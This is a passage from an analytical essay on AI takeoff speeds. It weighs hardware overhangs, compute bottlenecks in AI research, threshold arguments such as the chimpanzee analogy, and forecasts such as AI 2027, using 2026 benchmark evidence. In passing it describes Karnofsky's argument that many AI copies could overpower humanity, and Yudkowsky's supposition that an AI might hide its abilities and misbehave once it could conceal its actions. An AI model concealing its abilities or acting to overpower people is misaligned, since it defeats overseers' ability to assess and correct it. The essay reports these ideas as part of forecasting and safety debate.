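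It is less clear how much the copies could do. When training ends, the company wants the chips for customers and for training the next model. Running more copies would also leave less computing power for the experiments that AI researchers need. And a million copies are not equivalent to one much better mind. Yudkowsky argued this in 2008, writing that four chimpanzees don't add up to one human, and that only a foolish boss would replace a programmer with ten years' experience with ten programmers who each have one. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his ranking of what matters in minds, which puts quality first, then size and speed, and quantity last. The new overhang provides mostly quantity and some speed. Sandberg's remark about 10,000 researchers and a single year also applies to AI researchers.

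Larger estimates face a similar doubt. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, argued that AIs no smarter than people could still overpower humanity by quickly growing to rival it in number. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* questions whether anyone would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers who arrived within about a year, or could use them outside the few sectors that employ many knowledge workers. But an AI company with a long list of experiments to program could use them.

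Companies already run many copies of a model at once, as OpenAI did with the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, so the hardware surplus is real. No one has been able to test whether it would produce a takeoff, because the copies can't yet do all the work of AI researchers.

### Byrnes's new kind of AI

Steven Byrnes has kept the original premise almost intact. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that language models will never become superintelligent, but that a different kind of AI, which learns as the human brain does, eventually will. He guesses that developers could train such an AI from scratch to human level on something like one gaming graphics card.

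His main evidence is the brain's cortex, which he sees as a single learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building it have to fit into a rather small genome, and not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet. He thinks language models lack this core and that their developers make up for it with huge amounts of computing power and labour. If he is right, the growth of training compute since 2012 shows how much computing power the wrong method needs, which is a poor guide to how much the right one would need.

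Byrnes expects the new approach to look like a minor research topic until shortly before it succeeds. He thinks getting from its first impressive result to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of work, compared with the millions he finds in the *AI 2027* scenario. He puts the calendar time between these two points at two years at most, and perhaps zero if a single training run passes both.

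Byrnes expects this speed because he thinks language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which takes them quickly up to what people already know but not far beyond. A brain-like AI would have to work its way up by itself, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go. Once it could reach human understanding that way, he thinks, a little more work and training would take it further. In terms of Bostrom's ratio, recalcitrance would be so low that ordinary human effort would be enough. The AI might go on to improve itself, but only after the decisive part of the takeoff.

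Byrnes's figures are at least consistent with one another. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computation developers used for language models in 2022, or about 2 × 10²² operations if we start from GPT-4. An H100 can perform roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so ten at full speed would need about 12 days. He expects researchers to use about ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks.

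If that is all it takes, the boom in language models has created a much bigger overhang than people imagined in 2008. Colossus 2 could hold about 110,000 such training runs at once. Total chip sales through 2025 were 20.2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's method notes, reproduced in *Largest AI Data Center*. At one mind per H100-equivalent, that would be enough for about 20 million minds. Byrnes expects there to be enough chips for hundreds of millions.

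But those chips could also make the takeoff slower. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that people will find a poor version of the new algorithm before they find a good one, and will run it on a big cluster. If the first version needed a thousand times as much computing power as the final one, it would need about as much as GPT-4 did, or 4% of what Grok 4 took. A leading company could easily afford that. AI of the new kind might then do large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, and people would see it coming. The commenter adds that the core of today's language models is also simple enough to explain in about thirty pages, yet getting this far took many years of work.

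In reply to this kind of objection, Byrnes argues that something specific would have to keep the new AI impressive but short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't see what it would be. Slow gains in efficiency are one candidate. If efficiency improved fourfold a year, as Forethought estimates for current AI, closing a thousandfold gap would take five years.

In July 2026 he added a note on this point. He thinks the usual story that many small improvements have made language models several orders of magnitude more efficient is somewhat misleading. To the extent that it is true, he attributes it to the models' dependence on data and computing power, which a brain-like AI would not share. In the note he defends his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years but adds no new evidence about brain-like AI.

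I find the commenter more persuasive about the order of events. Getting a new method to work badly on plenty of hardware is much easier than getting it to work well on very little, and the hardware now exists. Byrnes's best answer is that nobody gives a huge cluster to an obscure line of research. That may have been true when clusters were scarce, but a company that spends tens of billions of dollars on chips can spare a few per cent of them for a promising idea.

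### Refuted for language models, untriggered for Byrnes

The premise of spare hardware, claim 3 in the earlier list, is ambiguous because training an AI takes much more computing power than running it. The premise looks true if we count only running. But people who imagined a takeoff in a basement counted training too, and in that sense the premise has failed for language models, whose developers reached each new level by using close to the most computing power they could get.

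Fourteen years of progress have contradicted the belief behind this premise, that software was holding AI back while hardware sat unused. A strict defender could say that the claim doesn't apply yet because the software for human-level AI hasn't arrived, but they would be ignoring the evidence against that belief.

For Byrnes's kind of AI, the premise has not yet been tested, because nobody has built one. He has said in advance what would count against his view. He would be wrong about the limits of language models if one founded a company and built it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, which he expects will never happen. He would be wrong about the takeoff if brain-like AI arrived but needed a giant cluster, or spent five years being useful before it surpassed people. The weakness is that this second test may not come until 2050, since he expects the new kind of AI in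 "probably 5 to 25 years". If language models become superintelligent first, his premise may never be tested.

The failure somewhat weakens a belief near the hard core, at least for Yudkowsky. He based the desktop guess on the idea that evolution produced a badly designed brain and that better algorithms could do far more with far less hardware. The same idea is one of his reasons for expecting high returns to intelligence well beyond the human level. He therefore resembles Ben more than Ann, and should be somewhat less confident that a few insights can replace a great deal of hardware. Shulman and Sandberg don't need to make a similar revision, because they worked out the consequences of both cases in advance.

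Neither response requires defenders to give up a core claim, but each depends on a different one. The argument from copies depends on the improvement loop, since a million AI researchers matter only if their research makes AI better. The copies would also provide the very fast start that could produce a burst of progress even if r is below 1. Byrnes doesn't need the loop because he expects so much spare hardware and so little remaining work. A defender can therefore drop either the loop or the spare hardware, but not both, because without either, AI would improve about as fast as people could find new ideas and manufacture chips.

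## The assumption that computing power is no bottleneck

A company that finishes training a human-level AI could run millions of copies of it as researchers, but the copies would need chips for their experiments as well as to run. AI researchers mostly test an idea by training a model with it. If those experiments have to wait for chips, adding another million copies would mainly increase the number of experiments waiting.

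Claim 4, that a shortage of compute won't hold AI researchers back, hardly seemed to matter in 2008, when Yudkowsky thought a clever enough AI might find better algorithms largely by thinking. After AI turned out to need enormous computing power, defenders of a fast takeoff had to rely on the claim much more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that most compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments, partly because researchers have to check that an algorithm still works in larger models.

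If each experiment took 100 H100 chips, a data centre the size of Colossus 2 could run about 11,000 experiments at once, leaving no chips to run the AI researchers themselves. With a million AI researchers, about 90 would have to share each experiment. The effect on progress depends on how well those 90 can make up for having only one experiment between them.

### How far labour can replace compute

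Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function. Let L be research labour, human or AI, and K the compute available for experiments, with both set to 1 today. If the two inputs have equal weights, research output Y is:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute. If σ is below 1, scarce compute limits output however much labour there is, and economists call the two inputs complements. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = √(K × L).

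Suppose that labour rises a thousandfold while compute stays at 1:

- With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and Y = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or about 2.
- With σ = 1, Y = √1,000, or about 32.
- With σ = 2, ρ is 0.5 and Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)², or about 266.

The table gives research output for other amounts of labour, as a multiple of today's.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
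| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | none |

The effect of σ grows with the increase in labour. It is modest when labour grows tenfold, but σ determines nearly the whole outcome when labour grows a millionfold. This makes σ hard to estimate from ordinary experience, because no company has ever multiplied its number of researchers by a thousand overnight.

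The equal weights also assume that 1% more labour would help research today as much as 1% more compute. If labour is currently the scarcer input, compute should have a smaller weight, which raises the ceiling. At σ = 0.5 the ceiling is 1 divided by compute's weight, so a weight of a quarter would allow a fourfold speed-up instead of a twofold one.

### Epoch AI's case for a bottleneck

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* observes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates. One explanation is that better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms, some of which are more efficient. If so, software progress might falter if hardware stopped improving, however much labour went into software research.

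Epoch AI later made the argument more precise, in a post that Tom Davidson quotes in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research, so Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. It concluded that if σ were similar for AI research, a takeoff driven by software alone would stop before efficiency had risen tenfold.

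Davidson calculates that a σ of 0.7 would cap software progress at about six times its present speed. By itself, that cap would still permit a fast takeoff. If software efficiency now doubles every six months, as Forethought estimates, it would double every month at the cap, and a 1,024-fold gain would take ten months.

But ideas also get harder to find, and once research output has reached its ceiling, more researchers can't compensate. Suppose λ is 1 and r is 1.2, Forethought's median. Each doubling then takes about 1.8 times as long as the last. If the first takes a month, the first three take six months and the tenth takes 15 years. Efficiency would rise eightfold in half a year and then more and more slowly, which fits Epoch AI's "less than an order of magnitude" quite well.

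In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) looked at which discoveries need large experiments. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago surveyed improvements to language models since about 2017 and tested several on a small model with 165 million parameters. Three improvements that help at any scale together made training about 3.5 times as efficient. The transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models, gives a 10- to 50-fold gain, but only in large models. Josephson estimates that ideas that help only large models account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. An AI confined to small experiments might discard these ideas as useless.

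That 99% comes almost entirely from the transformer and its derivatives, so it is nearly a sample of one. Developers short of compute have also done well. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, against 30.8 million for a comparable model from Meta, and on weaker chips. Josephson replies that DeepSeek's most useful techniques work best at scale.

### Davidson's replies

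Davidson doubts that we can learn much about AI research from factories. Estimates of σ often come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while a takeoff would change it by factors of thousands. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, because firms find ways to use whatever they have plenty of. And unlike washing-machine manufacturers, AI researchers can often test their ideas on tiny versions of their product.

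He lists several other ways to get more from the same chips. AI researchers could design better experiments, choose more carefully which ones to run, and stop unpromising ones early. They could also work on improvements that need little compute, such as better software for letting a model use tools. The bottleneck would stop progress only if it blocked all these routes.

The factory estimates also measure only the effect of adding workers and leave out the effect of making them smarter or faster. This is a real omission, because a takeoff is supposed to make researchers smarter as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey in which the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, though the survey covered only eight AI researchers and is thin evidence.

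His most important reply is that researchers need experiments rather than compute as such. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. In the production function, doubling both inputs doubles output whatever σ is, so the ceiling rises with every improvement.

This works only if experiments on models of a fixed ability remain informative. A sceptic can answer that progress depends on experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and that better algorithms don't reduce the compute those experiments need, because companies use the efficiency gains to train bigger models. Davidson points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run therefore fell each year for a decade, yet algorithms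 kept improving.

Josephson grants that this is a fair point but suspects it overlooks how much "small" experiments have grown. A test on a few hundred H100s is tiny next to a leading training run but enormous by the standards of a few years ago. I think Davidson has the stronger argument, at least for the early stages, because a company with a million chips can run thousands of mid-sized tests if those are enough to reveal a good idea.

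Davidson is less convincing when he rejects low ceilings as implausible. He finds it hard to believe that trillions of superintelligent researchers couldn't make software progress at least ten times as fast on today's chips. But the AI researchers Forethought interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck and suggested that abundant AI labour might speed up progress between two and 20 times. If "abundant" means a thousandfold increase, this range corresponds to a σ between 0.5 and about 0.93. The whole range is below 1, and much of it is below 0.83, which Davidson takes as the likely minimum.

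He thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1 and says the exact value within this range matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But in the table, a thousandfold rise in labour already makes research either 10 or 32 times as productive, depending on σ, so the choice matters more than he suggests. Still, even a tenfold increase is a huge acceleration. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute grows 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

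The production function also leaves out coordination. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that only so many researchers can work usefully at once, even if chips are plentiful. Some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, and a million researchers have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine their findings. Better tools can raise the limit, but inventing them also takes research. If the limit rises as fast as the supply of research effort, an explosion goes ahead as in the usual models. If it rises somewhat more slowly, the explosion is slower, and if it rises more slowly still, progress speeds up but then stops accelerating. Nobody has yet measured which case holds.

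### Estimates from AI companies' budgets

Rather than borrow a number from manufacturing, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI companies themselves. They first worked out what an explosion on fixed hardware requires. In the notation used earlier, where λ measures how much extra effort helps and β how quickly the easy ideas run out:

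- If σ is above 1, λ must be larger than β.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's weight must be larger than β.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

They consider the last condition implausible, since human researchers working at a constant rate would then be enough to set off an explosion. Even the middle case is hard to meet. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute two-thirds of the weight, which cuts the returns to AI labour to about a third, below the threshold.

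Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies respond to prices. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company with σ = 1 will buy ten times as much compute per employee. With σ = 0.5 it will buy only about three times as much, because the extra chips are of little use without extra people. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of staff, wages, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and measured how the ratio of compute to staff changed with relative prices.

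The paper first estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this estimate labour replaces compute easily, and an intelligence explosion is possible. The paper then counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, dividing each company's research compute by the amount it used for training. A unit of compute has become much cheaper, but an experiment near the frontier has become more expensive because the models are so much larger. The second estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, so the paper treats the result as roughly zero, which would mean that no amount of extra labour helps without more frontier experiments.

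Whitfill and Wu note that if the first version were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result, so the change counts against it. But the second version has a worse problem with its data. Companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this fixes the number of frontier experiments by assumption. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that experiments take most of the compute spending, although the two figures may cover different things.

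I don't put much weight on either estimate. Their disagreement is more useful because it shows the dispute is mainly about whether research needs experiments near the frontier. A company could test this by randomly assigning compute budgets to its research teams, as *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes.

### What happened inside the companies in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have released a little evidence about what limits their own research. In September 2026 OpenAI called compute "another gating factor for progress" and said it might matter more as other bottlenecks eased.

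A security measure that summer provided a rough test of this assumption. On 7 August, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure research environments. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers moved other models' training and experiments onto the freed chips, which offset about 85% of the drop. They evidently had other work waiting, as one would expect if compute was scarce. But we can't tell how valuable that work was, and a long list of mediocre experiments would have filled the chips just as quickly.

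Writing code no longer seems to be the limit at Anthropic. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by an AI model, quotes one researcher there as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". It also reports that METR saw no significant bottleneck in compute for experiments over the following year. Both statements can be true if Anthropic can keep buying chips, but a takeoff on fixed hardware would have to happen without new ones.

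Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this point to reinterpret METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up. By Tadepalli's account, METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. But if AI makes researchers twice as productive, a sensible company will also want to double its research compute so that they can test the extra ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

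software progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If labour and compute both double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Multiplying 55% by METR's 80% gives AI's share of the acceleration, 44%. If labour had doubled while compute stayed fixed, progress would have been only 46% faster.

Davidson had argued that the speed-up should raise confidence in an explosion unless compute for experiments had also grown faster. Tadepalli gives reason to think that it probably had. But Tadepalli infers this from what Anthropic had good reason to do, and extra chips may have been too expensive to buy in proportion. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how its research compute changed over the year.

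### How far the damage would spread

Claim 4 looks like a typical auxiliary assumption, because someone could be wrong about the supply of chips for experiments and still be right about intelligence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats it this way, openly leaving compute bottlenecks out of its model to study how AI labour replaces human labour.

The deletion test gives a different result for any takeoff that relies on software alone. Suppose σ is well below 1 and better algorithms don't reduce the compute that the important experiments need. AI can still improve AI, and each new model is still a better researcher than the last, but its extra ability does almost nothing to speed up the next improvement. A large number of AI researchers can't produce a burst of progress either, because they too have to wait for experiments. So the claim that compute is no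 bottleneck belongs to the protective belt of the fast-takeoff view in general, but the software-only version depends on it.

Byrnes's version of the fast-takeoff view would mostly escape the objection that computing power is a bottleneck, because he expects training runs so small that any large company could do thousands of them at once.

A computing bottleneck would damage Yudkowsky's view more deeply. He inferred from the power of intelligence that a superintelligence would need few experiments, which is close to claim 4, much as Ben inferred that a small project would win. If a thousandfold increase in excellent AI labour only doubled the pace of research, that would be evidence against high returns to intelligence, at least in AI research, where a takeoff most depends on them.

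Defenders have begun to revise the claim without abandoning the feedback loop. Davidson writes that his earlier report with Eth assumed σ = 1, which he now thinks is probably a bit too high. He expects computing power to become a bottleneck, but only late in a takeoff. He made this revision before any prediction had failed and attached a probability to it. The claim remains largely untested, since no company has yet had a vast supply of capable AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips. Trammell proposes a small-scale test that gives increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem and the same amount of time.

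### Faster chips as a fallback

If software alone can't produce a takeoff, AI might improve the hardware too. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, and builds more chips with the help of robots. Epoch AI agrees that the case for accelerating growth is much stronger if computing power increases as software improves.

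AI has already begun to help with chip design. *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models improved a coming AMD graphics chip by 14% in measures of performance, power use and area, and cut a year's development to less than five months. *AI models deliver up to 14% chip design gains in AMD collaboration* (webindia123, 2026) reports that 14% was the largest gain, and that some of the changes are already in designs AMD has sent for manufacturing. If chips normally double in performance every two years, a 14% gain equals about four and a half months of ordinary progress.

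Chips still have to be manufactured after they are designed. If, for example, a new generation took a year to design and another year to manufacture, test and install, cutting the design time to five months would shorten the cycle from 24 months to 17. Instant design would shorten it to 12. If each generation doubled performance, ten generations would take ten years even with instant design, whereas software improving at six times its present speed would need ten months for the same gain. Better designers might more than double performance per generation, but each generation would still take a year. Once existing factories are full, increasing chip production would take even longer, unless robots could build new factories much faster than people do.

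These delays would also slow software progress. When labour is plentiful and σ is below 1, research output rises roughly in proportion to compute, so software research speeds up only as fast as new chips arrive. Shulman and Sandberg described this hardware-limited case in 2010, so defenders did not invent the fallback after their view ran into trouble.

Defenders who now rely on chips can keep both candidates for the core, AI that improves AI and high returns to intelligence, but they give up the short timescale. In Yudkowsky's reactor analogy, gains from new factories are the delayed neutrons, too slow to drive the explosion he expected. The rise would probably take many years and involve much of the world's industry, which is closer to the gradual "combustion" that Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson than to FOOM.

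## The assumption of a human-level threshold

Slow chip factories would matter less if AI could make a large leap with the chips it already has. The main reason to expect such a leap is an analogy with human evolution. A human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same design, yet only humans have reached the Moon. According to claim 5, AI will cross a similar threshold, improving for years without mattering very much and then speeding up sharply once it nears human ability.

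### From chimpanzees to humans

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees with the step from chimpanzees to humans. Each step roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but the first produced somewhat cleverer monkeys, while the second led to mathematics, guns and spaceships.

Yudkowsky thinks that whatever separates people from chimpanzees can't be very complicated, because natural selection adds genes slowly. It must also be very general, because a brain that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals could later design a nuclear plant without evolving new circuitry. He concludes that some small change to a mind's design must make it good at nearly everything, and that AI developers might find such a change too.

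AI's effect on society can leap even if its intelligence grows at a steady rate. Suppose an AI's IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about it, and nobody outside the field notices. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society.

The timing is also suggestive, though the comparison is very forced. The human and chimpanzee lines separated about seven million years ago, which is 1.4% of the time since complex animals appeared. The same share of AI's history since 1955 is about one year.

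### A slightly worse version first

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that people nearly always build a slightly worse version of a technology before the real thing, though he granted that nuclear weapons were a big exception. A slightly worse version of an incredibly powerful AI would still be very powerful, so it would already have changed the world by the time its successor arrived.

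Christiano answers the chimpanzee argument by pointing out that evolution was not selecting for scientific ability. Chimpanzees that were slightly better at science would not have had more offspring, so an easy improvement went unused until our ancestors happened to adopt a way of life that rewarded it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department, and whose sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight when it finally does. AI companies are always trying to make their products more useful, so they should find any easy change that makes a product ten times better while the product is still weak.

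Yudkowsky replied that the small change exists regardless of what evolution was selecting for. That is true, but it doesn't show when developers will find the change, and a sudden takeoff requires them to find it late.

Christiano also proposed a test under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore involve growth of about 19% a year over those four years. According to Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, the latest doubling, up to 2019, took 19 years. From 1100 to 1913, each doubling took between a half and about a third as long as the one before, but every doubling since has taken more than half as long as its predecessor. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be more abrupt than any of these accelerations, though AI Impacts found a plausible precedent around the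 agricultural revolution.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows that the test offers little comfort. Suppose AI can replace people perfectly, human output stays at 1, and AI output triples every year.

| Years from when AI output matches people's | AI output | Total output | Growth over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| −3 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| −2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
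| −1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| +1 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Suppose people's output stays at 1 while AI output triples each year. Total output first doubles in a single year just after AI output has matched people's. Over the four years before that, it rises from 1.01 to 2, and a little ordinary growth in people's output would make this a full doubling. Under Christiano's definition, a takeoff is slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, so this takeoff counts as slow even though annual growth rises from 2% to 100% in four years. If AI output quadrupled each year instead, the takeoff would count as fast. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, so he and Yudkowsky were much closer to each other than either was to most economists.

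### Yudkowsky's replies of 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky answered Christiano's post point by point, and the two then argued over chat. Yudkowsky thought world output was the wrong thing to watch. He pointed out that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the remaining delay is bureaucratic, so an AI that did it in an hour would barely affect output. An AI powerful enough to ignore the bureaucrats need not have raised output first. He expected growth to stay near 5% a year until a superintelligent AI killed everyone. An AI might also hide its abilities. If it could conceal only 95% of its actions, it would have reason to behave well, and it would misbehave only once it could conceal them all.

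He also denied that a precursor with most of a technology's ideas must have much of its effect. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. A reactor with a multiplication factor of 0.999 is nearly the same machine as one with a factor of 1.001, but the chain reaction grows only in the second. He added that, whatever happens, people will be able to look back and find earlier systems that seem to have led up to it.

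This is a fair warning about hindsight, but it also makes his view hard to test. If a sudden takeoff is compatible with any precursor, and world output stays on trend until the end, very little observed beforehand would count against it. Christiano pressed him for predictions and offered some of his own. He expected AI to move slowly through the human range on many tasks. For instance, he expected coding assistants to start out poor, improve gradually, and greatly speed up programming before any takeoff.

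Christiano was right about programming, where AI took several years to go from finishing lines of code to writing most of the code at a company like Anthropic. AlphaGo Zero's rapid rise past the best Go players fits Yudkowsky's picture better, but it was limited to one game. The economic test cannot be settled yet, because world output has not come close to doubling in four years, let alone one.

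### Davidson's range of tasks

Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) uses two thresholds instead of a single human-level one. It measures takeoff as the time from when AI could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to when it could readily do all of them. It weights each task by what people earn doing it. "Readily" means that a firm could profitably hand the task to AI within a year.

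The calculation at the centre of the model is simple:

length of takeoff = difficulty gap / speed of crossing it

The gap is the increase in effective compute (computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms) that developers need to train the more capable AI. In the decade before 2023, the effective compute of the largest training runs grew about tenfold a year. Davidson expected it to grow faster as investors took notice and AI began to help with research. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give three cases.

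| Case | Gap in effective compute | Growth per year | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10-fold | 100-fold | 6 months |
| Median | 3,000-fold | 20-fold | about 3 years |
| Conservative | 100 million-fold | 3-fold | 16 years |

Davidson put about 15% on a takeoff of less than a year and 40% on one of more than five years. He thought superintelligence would probably follow full automation within another year. These forecasts don't rely on a jump in capability. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares a fast but continuous takeoff to Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point on it is much higher than the points a millimetre away.

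So claim 5 fails the deletion test for a core claim, because takeoff can be fast without a threshold. Davidson also found a flaw in the chimpanzee argument, which places chimpanzees a little below humans on a single scale of intelligence. AI may be far better suited to some tasks than to others, so it could do a fifth of the world's cognitive work long before it could do the rest. This was his main reason for thinking takeoff might take more than five years.

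He acknowledged the objection that 20% is an arbitrary point from which to start measuring. In his slides he answers it by giving the speed of economic growth at several dates instead. In the median case, world output is doubling every 21 years when full automation is ten years away, every 8.4 years when it is five years away, every 2.4 years when it is two years away, and every 0.7 years when it is one year away.

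### The milestones of AI 2027

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which accompanies the *AI 2027* scenario, splits the transition into four milestones, three of them about AI research. It assumes that the first milestone arrives in March 2027 and that computing power for training does not grow.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Median date | Speed-up of software progress | Time people alone would need to reach the next |
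|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best coder's work in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all of AI research | July 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best person | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best person | April 2028 | 2,000 | – |

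Kokotajlo and Lifland also allowed a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. Otherwise, they estimated, people working without AI would need about 118 years to get from the first milestone to the last, and AI would do it in 13 months. Their 80% range for when superintelligence arrives runs from June 2027 to after 2100, and they later added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

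The forecasters estimate that a superhuman coder does the programming about 100 times as fast, but that research as a whole goes only five times as fast, because people still choose the experiments and everyone still waits for them to run. The larger multipliers come from automating the skill of choosing experiments, which the forecasters call research taste.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the forecast and moved the full automation of coding three to five years later. Lifland's own median became mid-2032. He gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within one year of that point and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. The group attributed the delay mainly to better modelling of how AI speeds up research, and less to new evidence. They made the change more than a year before the forecast date of March 2027, so they were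 not explaining away a failed prediction. But the change does postpone the test, and in some of their simulations progress stalls before superintelligence unless the company gets more computing power.

### Why no single moment counts as human level

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in 2026, Greg Brockman said that AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can) had arrived. According to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki described the same model as the automated research intern he had been waiting for. The word "intern" suggests a lower level of ability than "AGI" does.

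Both descriptions are partly right because the model's abilities are uneven. *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at programming.

Tests on paid work give a broader picture. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The researchers gave AI agents the same brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent in October 2025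 succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

A rise in success rate from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months could come from steady improvement rather than the crossing of a threshold. Mazeika and colleagues also give agents Elo ratings, like those of chess players. On that scale, an agent with a 2.5% success rate is about 636 points below the professionals, and one with a 41.3% success rate is about 61 points below, which makes the average gain 44 points a month. At a constant pace, the success rate would have been about 7% after four months, 16% after eight and 41% after thirteen. Many projects are of similar difficulty, so an agent that improves steadily fails nearly all of them at first, then passes many within a short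 time.

This test also compares the AI with a different specialist on each project. No animator could also do the architect's work, so an AI that succeeds on 41% of the projects already has a wider range than any one freelancer, even though it falls short of the relevant professional on most of them. Whether it has reached human level depends on whether we compare it with a single freelancer or with the specialist for each project. The score also somewhat overstates the agents' ability, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve dealing with other people.

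In October, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the marks, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They suggest that ordinary benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work because they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models for the test.

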